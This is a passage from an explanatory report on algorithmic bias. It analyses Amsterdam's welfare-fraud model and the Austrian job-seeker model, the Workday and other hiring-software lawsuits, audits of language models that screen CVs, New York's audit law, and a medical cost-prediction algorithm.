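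As in the COMPAS dispute, the impossibility theorem rules out full equality on all the measures, but not narrowing every gap at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and compares them to whack-a-mole, with reduced bias on one measure always increasing it on another.

By the city's own figures, the first model found about 59% of the cases that merited investigation among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch applicants. Suppose better data allowed it to find 55% in each group, and one in five of its flags was wrong in each.

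| | First model: non-Dutch, Dutch | Improved model: non-Dutch, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53%, 35% | 41%, 32% |
| False positive rate | 44%, 26% | 20%, 12% |
| False positive share | 18%, 14% | 8%, 6% |
| False discovery rate | 33%, 40% | 20%, 20% |

Every gap is smaller, but only the last one disappears. Amsterdam's trade-off resulted from how it corrected this model with the data it had.

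### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register.

The skew reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but they rose, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications worth investigating.

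More than half of the cases the model learned from were investigation-worthy, so it probably scored ordinary applicants too high, which would explain the rise in investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the 0.56 threshold, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

Chance could explain part of this result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, a gap of about 22%. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in seven. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the figure would be about one time in thirty. The result for women is therefore a warning sign but weak evidence of a lasting bias. The reversal by nationality adds less confirmation than it seems, because many of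 the same people, such as Dutch women, count in both comparisons.

Another possible cause is drift, a change over time in the people or conditions a model deals with. The pilot came more than a year after the last of the test applications. If the new applicants had different housing or finances, the same model could make different mistakes. Reweighting may also have overcorrected. That would fit the reversal by nationality better than the reversal by sex, because the developers had tried to correct for nationality but not for sex.

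A parallel check by caseworkers would have helped to separate these explanations. If caseworkers had also become more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants that summer, a change in the applicants would be the more likely cause. The published accounts conflict on whether this check took place. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

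Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. He conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Better results with Austrian job seekers

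A study from Austria gives a more favourable picture of mitigation. In 2018 the public employment service introduced AMAS, a system that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, to help caseworkers decide who would get support such as training. People with a chance above 66% of finding work soon were to get less help, because they were expected to manage without it. In 2020 the data protection authority banned the system for lack of a legal basis, and litigation followed.

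Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt a simplified AMAS from its published coefficients and tried it on 678 job seekers in Vienna, all under 25. They also trained their own model on 70% of these people and tested both models on the other 30%, about 200 people. A false positive here is someone who the model predicts will find work but who does not, and who therefore misses out on help. Both models made this mistake more often with women.

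| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Gap between women and men in share expected to find work | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS, rebuilt | 67% | 7% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AMAS, predictions adjusted by sex | 64% | 11% | 2 points | 4 points |
| New model | 69% | 13% | 30 points | 23 points |
| New model, reweighted | 66% | 11% | 10 points | 9 points |
| New model, inputs recoded to hide sex | 64% | 19% | 9 points | 6 points |
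| New model, trained with a fairness constraint | 66% | 13% | 12 points | 0 points |
| New model, predictions adjusted by sex | 65% | 17% | 3 points | 3 points |

All the methods in the table narrowed both gaps, which is further evidence against the whack-a-mole claim. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most methods improved fairness "without compromising performance". This slightly overstates the result, since accuracy fell by three to five points.

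The average also doesn't show which group the new model made worse off. In the last row, the model's gap in false positives shrinks from 23 points to 3, but its overall false positive rate rises from 13% to 17%. A rough calculation from the sample's mix of women and men suggests that the rate fell from about 28% to 19% for women and rose from about 5% to 16% for men. Much of the gap closed because more men who needed help would not have received it.

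These results do not conflict with Amsterdam's. Smart Check also looked fair after reweighting when tested on applications more recent than its training data, and the new skew appeared only in the live pilot. The Austrian models were never tested in a live pilot. Their test group was also small, with only about 50 women who did not find work, so five more or fewer mistakes would change the women's false positive rate by ten percentage points.

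The label is also open to doubt because it counted people as re-employed if they had at least 90 days of work within seven months. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women may have done better on this measure because they took more short-term jobs. A model could therefore be fair as measured by this label and still deny help to women whose jobs would soon end.

### What fairness methods cannot decide

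The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, how far fairness methods can detect and prevent discrimination. In her report, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), Weerts argues that correcting a gap without finding its cause is often ineffective and can do harm.

The same gap can have several causes, but a method that simply minimises the gap treats them all alike. A model may predict less well for one group because it has too little data about that group, in which case developers need more data or better inputs. The label may be wrong, for instance because officials judged some groups more harshly, and then developers need a new label or freshly checked cases. Or the label may be right and reflect a real inequality, such as more mistakes on forms by people whose first language isn't Dutch, which an office could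 address with clearer information.

Nobody in Amsterdam established whether the gap by nationality came from mislabelling or from a real difference between the groups. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled non-Western applicants as worth investigating more often than others, reweighting shifted the model in the right direction but could not identify which labels were wrong. If the difference was real, reweighting made the model underestimate errors in one group and overestimate them in the other.

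Weerts also sets out four questions that someone has to answer before a comparison of groups can say much about discrimination:

- **What counts as a disadvantage?** Being selected for a fraud check does, in her account, even if the check finds nothing.
- **Which characteristics matter?** Amsterdam corrected for nationality and did not examine parenthood.
- **Who is the right comparison group?** For fraud checks on small firms in one industry, it is the other firms in that industry, not the whole Dutch population.
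- **How large a gap requires action?** The answer depends on whether the selection serves a legitimate aim, works, and does no more harm than the aim justifies.

No formula answers these questions, and the data needed to calculate error rates are often missing. A welfare office usually knows the truth only about people it chose to investigate. To estimate how often a model wrongly flags people or misses errors, the office would ideally check a random sample, including people who don't look suspicious. Some of the 14 data specialists Weerts interviewed said random checks were hard to justify to inspectors, who saw little point in them. None of the 14 reported using the debiasing methods from the research literature.

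In its summary of the report, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), the College voor de Rechten van de Mens tells organisations to leave out a variable when the statistics are uncertain. If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and no remedy can be found, they may not use it at all. By this strict standard, Amsterdam could not have defended continuing the pilot on the grounds that the evidence of bias was inconclusive.

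### Whether the city should have built it

Some of the people Smart Check was meant to help had opposed it from the start. The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The developers dropped age and several other inputs in response to the council's comments, but the council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

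Arithmetic supports the point about proportion. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. If a model caught all 30 and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, investigators would still pursue 48 or 49 honest people. The city could reply that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt too, and that caseworkers were already investigating many people without cause.

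Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to both the reweighting and the project itself. He wrote to officials that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. More data could partly address this objection, since it concerns testing. But he also thought it illegitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour, an objection that greater accuracy would not address. He asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

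Officials had a serious argument, because the city's tests had found that its caseworkers were biased too. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that ending the pilot meant going back to this process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing system discriminated, but she did not see that as a reason to add a computer system that might do the same.

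Whether the model was an improvement depends on how it compared with caseworkers, and the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer it. Its mistakes, like theirs, fell more often on women and Dutch applicants, and it led to more investigations without finding errors more reliably. A better model might have outperformed the caseworkers, but it would still have faced the objection that the city should not profile applicants at all.

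That dispute continues in the Netherlands. *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Eindhoven University's magazine Cursor, reports that Weerts has some sympathy with Amnesty International's view that the government should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. She thinks it should be possible to use them properly in some cases, but doubts that it is worth the effort and suggests that preventing fraud might be a better use of that effort. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

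Bodaar says Amsterdam will not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on the biases of its human caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

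## Hiring software and the spread of errors across employers

Amsterdam's model assessed nearly 1,600 applications in its pilot, but hiring software reaches far more people, and many employers buy it from the same few suppliers. Hiring is therefore a good place to test NIST's statement that AI can increase the speed and scale of biases. Software can apply a discriminatory rule faster within one company and spread the same mistake to companies that never consult each other.

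### A rule that rejected older applicants

The first kind of case does not require advanced technology. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In *iTutorGroup to Pay $365,000 to Settle EEOC Discriminatory Hiring Suit* (2023), the EEOC said the company had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in this way.

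One applicant uncovered the rule when she applied twice. The company rejected her first application, which gave her real date of birth. She then sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled, so no court ruled on the facts, but it is hard to explain the two replies without an age rule. If the EEOC's account is right, this was disparate treatment, and a clerk could have applied the same rule by hand. The clerk would have had to read each application and turn down good candidates one at a time, though, and might have objected or made exceptions. The software did neither.

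### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about hiring software is against a supplier, Workday, which sells personnel software, including a platform employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Derek Mobley's allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday, and all of them had turned him down. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that, he says, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to Unum for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. His CV said he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black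 college, so the software could have used the year and the college as proxies for his age and race.

At that stage Judge Rita Lin had to treat the allegations as true and decide only whether they amounted to a plausible claim. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

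Lin also had to decide whether anti-discrimination law covers software suppliers. She held that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so it appeared that nobody would be liable unless the supplier was.

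In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California opened the age claim to other applicants in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). People aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin wrote that a person with a "low" score could qualify.

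This kind of certification requires "substantial allegations" of a common policy, not proof, and its only effect is that the court tells potential members about the case. Workday objected that the group would be too big, since employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that alleged discrimination on a large scale was no reason to withhold notice. The 1.1 billion figure includes rejections by employers who had every AI feature switched off, so it does not measure how many decisions the AI influenced.

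In July 2025, Lin extended the group to people assessed by a second set of tools, HiredScore, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In March 2026, she ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims about age, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday asked for permission to make an immediate appeal against that ruling, but Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

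The "California lawsuit" against Workday in June 2026 headlines is this same case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes a ruling that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the alleged screening took place at the company's California headquarters. Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the tools use medical leave and employment gaps as proxies for ill health.

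In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that they cited a Workday witness who said employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

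### How strong the evidence against Workday is

The plaintiffs' own figures suggest caution in treating a hundred rejections in a row as overwhelming evidence. If employers made 27 million offers for 356 million applications, about 7.6% of applications succeeded. At that rate, chance alone would leave about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times (roughly 375 in a million) with Mobley's record. Real applicants differ in their chances, so the true number could be much higher. Lin did not rely only on the count, and Mobley's rejection for a job he was already doing is harder to explain by chance.

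The rejection after 55 minutes is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of bias, because an employer can set a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a certain licence, and software will apply it even in the middle of the night. Under Lin's reasoning about spreadsheets, Workday would not be responsible for such a rejection.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's defence. The company says that its customers decide whom to reject, that each customer switches on and configures features separately, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

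If those numbers are right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the disputed features, and Workday's AI influenced far fewer decisions than the platform's size suggests. The comparison is weaker evidence that the tools are unbiased. People whom nearly every employer rejects will have similar results with and without the software, even if it makes their chances somewhat worse. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance with the features on and off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case did not include it.

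A separate Californian suit concerns secrecy rather than discrimination. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold AI gathers information about applicants without their knowledge and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. They want applicants to have the rights people already have over credit reports, such as seeing and correcting them. Eightfold argues that the credit reporting law does not cover software employers use internally, and in April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the suit as pending on 1 October. As in the welfare example, the objection is to the procedure, so equal scores for every group would not resolve it.

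### Ten employers and one mistake

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten follow the same software, they all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten reject her is one in five.

Most real labour markets lie between these extremes. The table works out some cases, all with the same 20% error rate at each employer.

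| How the employers decide | Chance that all ten wrongly reject her |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Five share one model, five decide independently | 1 in 15,625 |
| All ten see the same score but follow it only half the time | about 1 in 830 |
| Five use one model, five use another | 1 in 25 |
| All ten follow the same model | 1 in 5 |

The third row is closest to Workday's description of its product, in which a recruiter sees a score and then makes up her own mind. The score is wrong in one case out of five. When it is wrong, each employer has a 60% chance of rejecting the applicant, because half of recruiters follow the score and a fifth of the other half make the same mistake unaided. The chance that all ten employers reject the applicant is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. Since the score is wrong only a fifth of the time, the overall chance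 is about one in 830. Recruiters who think for themselves half the time therefore prevent most total exclusions, but these exclusions are still about 12,000 times as common as with independent decisions.

In every row of the table, the average qualified applicant receives two wrongful rejections, but sharing a model changes how those rejections are distributed. When employers' mistakes are independent, 89% of qualified applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, and almost everyone gets an offer somewhere. When all the employers share a model, 80% are never wrongly rejected and the other 20% get no offers. Testing any single employer's error rate would give the same result in both cases.

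Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers, too, can lose from sharing an algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their own recruiters. In an invented example, two employers each hire one person from the same three applicants, only one of whom is strong. The employers choose in random order. A recruiter ranks the strong applicant first 60% of the time, and otherwise ranks her second or third with equal probability. An algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time.

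With two separate recruiters, the first employer hires the strong applicant 60% of the time. If it misses her, the second employer assesses the two remaining applicants independently and picks her 70% of the time, so her total chance of a job is 88%. With a shared algorithm, the second employer takes the next name on the same list, so she gets a job if the algorithm ranks her first (70%) or second (15%), for a total of 85%. The better algorithm leads to worse hiring overall because the second employer doesn't make its own assessment.

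The employers cannot easily avoid this outcome, because each does better by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does. If the other employer keeps its recruiter, switching raises a company's chance of hiring the strong applicant from 44% to 50.5%. If the other has already switched, following it raises the chance from 40.5% to 42.5%. Once both have switched, each has a 42.5% chance, lower than the 44% they had when both used recruiters. This result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than the recruiters. An algorithm that ranked the strong applicant first 90% of the time would beat the separate recruiters even when both employers used it.

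In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) calculated the ratio of the number of people who received a bad outcome from every system to the number expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each failed 20% of people independently, both would fail 4%, so if both actually failed 8%, the ratio would be two. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. The effects were generally larger for individuals than for groups, so comparing average outcomes by race or sex would miss part of the problem.

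Employers that buy hiring software from different suppliers may still get the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

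Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary rejection is wrong when the same rule shuts a person out of a large part of the job market, not wrong in itself, as is commonly thought. A single employer who rejects people for a silly reason usually does them no moral wrong of this kind, since they can apply elsewhere. On this view, a model that penalised an unusual CV layout could become unfair as more employers adopted it, even if its code stayed the same and it burdened no protected group.

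### Audits of language models that read CVs

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) measured biases that shared models might spread. They tested three models that compare texts by turning them into lists of numbers. Using more than 500 real CVs and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, they added names to the CVs that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, then checked which CVs the models ranked as the closest matches. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

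These percentages are the share of tests with a statistically significant difference, and with so many comparisons even a small difference can be significant. People often quote them as the size of the disadvantage, but the 85% figure doesn't mean that white applicants beat Black applicants 85% of the time.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly varied experience, education and names. The models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores than white men with similar records. If an employer used a cutoff score, these gaps would change a candidate's chance of passing it by about one to three percentage points.

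In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for each of 70 professions. He swapped the names to cancel out differences in quality. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. The order of the CVs, which is unrelated to merit, affected the choice more than gender did, and no law protects candidates who are listed second.

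Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. They gave several leading models CVs that differed only in the name and asked which applicants should get an interview. When the prompt contained only a bare job description and an anti-bias instruction, the gaps in interview rates were negligible. The researchers then kept the anti-bias instruction but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, gaps of up to 12% appeared.

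The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what Wilson and Caliskan had found. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their results do not contradict each other, but it is unsafe to assume that a bias found in one model will have the same direction in another. Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer race from a candidate's college, and that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

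Their own remedy was to find the patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to race and gender, and set them to a neutral value while the model read a CV. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1% and always to under 2.5%, with little loss of performance on other tasks. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot normally do this, because it has no access to the model's internal activity, but the supplier could do it for all its customers at once. Newer models have since replaced those in all these audits, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but the failure of a prompt that had passed its test is still a reason to take care over how such prompts are tested.

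Some advantages in hiring are unrelated to protected groups. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models are more likely to choose CVs they generated. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their CVs with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An applicant could therefore improve her chances by correctly guessing which model the employer uses.

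Suppliers often answer such findings by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this defence by having 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. Real recruiters have more at stake and may be more careful, but they may also be busier. If they behave at all similarly, the ten employers who see the same score are closer to the bottom of the table than Workday's description implies.

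### What New York's required audit leaves out

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to make hiring decisions or substantially assist them only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

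The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The comparison covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

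This is a test of demographic parity, and it does not measure how many qualified people the tool rejects. It can also hide gaps when auditors pool the records of several employers, as the city's rules allow in some circumstances. Suppose two companies each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. One advances 60 men and 40 women, and the other advances 40 men and 60 women. The pooled ratio is 1.0, but the ratio at each company is 0.67.

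The audits required by law don't cover age or disability. An audit that complied with the law would therefore provide no evidence about the age claim that more than 15,000 people have joined against Workday. Adding age would be fairly easy, since dates of birth or graduation are often available. Adding disability would be harder, because American law generally forbids employers to ask about it before making a job offer. Disabilities also vary so much that an average for all disabled applicants could hide the exclusion of deaf applicants.

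A complaint from Colorado suggests what such an audit would miss. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, filed it in March 2025 on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. When she applied for promotion, Intuit required a video interview on a platform made by HireVue. According to the complaint, she asked for a human captioner because automatic captions are less accurate, and Intuit refused. She did not get the job and received feedback that she should practise "active listening".

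Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used an AI assessment in this interview. Even if that is correct, the complaint describes a barrier that selection rates do not reveal. The audit would count D.K. as one Indigenous woman who was not selected, but she objects that she needed captions to understand the questions. Equal selection rates would not have helped her or the stammering applicant in the video test.

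The law has also had little effect on employers' behaviour. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a hiring tool. Missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some had no such tool and others may have decided that theirs did not "substantially assist" decisions. Each employer makes that judgement itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

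The penalties are up to $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they matter only if somebody looks for violations. New York's State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city agency in charge had received two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Applicants rarely know that software has assessed them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will detect few violations.

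### The comparison with human recruiters

The case against hiring software depends on how it compares with the recruiters it replaces, and there is good evidence that those recruiters discriminate. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They assigned names at random, so any difference in replies by name had to come from the employers. Companies contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and about 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

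That is about the same size as the gaps of one to three points that An and colleagues found in language models. The comparison is only rough, because the first study measured replies from employers and the second measured scores above a cutoff. It supports neither the idea that software has made the average bias much worse nor the idea that software has removed it.

The human gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, while many others showed little or no difference. A Black applicant who met with bias at one company could still find fair treatment at another. If the fairer companies bought the same biased tool as the rest, she would lose that chance, even if the average gap stayed at two points. Human mistakes are not independent either. Recruiters at different companies may all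 distrust a gap in a CV or an unfamiliar university, so one in ten million is too low an estimate for hiring without software.

Some direct evidence also favours automation. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines, to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. They also reported gender discrimination about half as often. The experiment covered one employer in one industry, and the AI did not choose whom to hire, so the result does not carry over to software that rejects applicants automatically.

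The best argument for central systems is that they are easier to correct. Retraining 1,000 recruiters is slow, and nobody can rerun their decisions with a different name on the CV. Researchers can run that test on a model thousands of times, and the supplier can then change the model for every employer. In the example with ten employers, halving the shared model's error rate would immediately cut the share of applicants shut out everywhere from one in five to one in ten. Kline and colleagues found a similar pattern among human employers, with companies that handled recruitment more centrally tending to discriminate less.

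This can happen only if someone has both the data and a reason to look. Workday says it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups. It has also told the court that its contracts bar it from looking at its customers' applications and that it cannot determine applicants' ages. Lin noted that the contracts make an exception for court orders and that graduation years could stand in for age. So far, only a lawsuit has raised the possibility of using them.

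## Two American medical scores, one without race and one adjusted for it

People often try to make a decision fair by leaving out a protected trait, as Amsterdam's developers did with nationality. Two scores from American medicine show how well this works. One ignored race, and researchers found that it favoured white patients over equally sick Black patients. The other multiplied Black patients' results by a fixed number, which kidney specialists long believed made those results accurate.

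### A score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so many hospitals use an algorithm to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used commercial algorithms. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

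The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but it did not use race. Yet at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

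The gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, which they treated as a measure of need for care. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The score was close to unbiased by the calibration test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS.

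Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, to simplify, that each condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then both cost $8,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly would give them the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. Better predictions would not help, because predicting costs accurately, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

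All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. The paper suggests other causes, such as distrust of the health system, discrimination by doctors, poor transport, and jobs or childcare that leave no time for appointments. It cites an experiment in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests many of them got treatment late.

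Predicting cost was an ordinary choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, insurers already hold the cost data, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies have built similar tools. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the label would have passed a conventional check, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. But it is a poor measure of need when some people have less access to care.

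### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each algorithm put in its top 3%.

| Label | Black patients as a share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|---|
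| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%, but the group then included fewer of the most expensive patients. A hospital that cared only about total spending might still prefer to predict cost, though the programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, which favours predicting illness.

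The larger change often quoted from the same paper, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation with the original commercial score. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The result estimates how far the selection was from treating equal illness equally, not what any new label achieved.

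Doctors made the final decision about many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. Leaving the final decision to a person was also a weak safeguard in the experiment with hiring recommendations.

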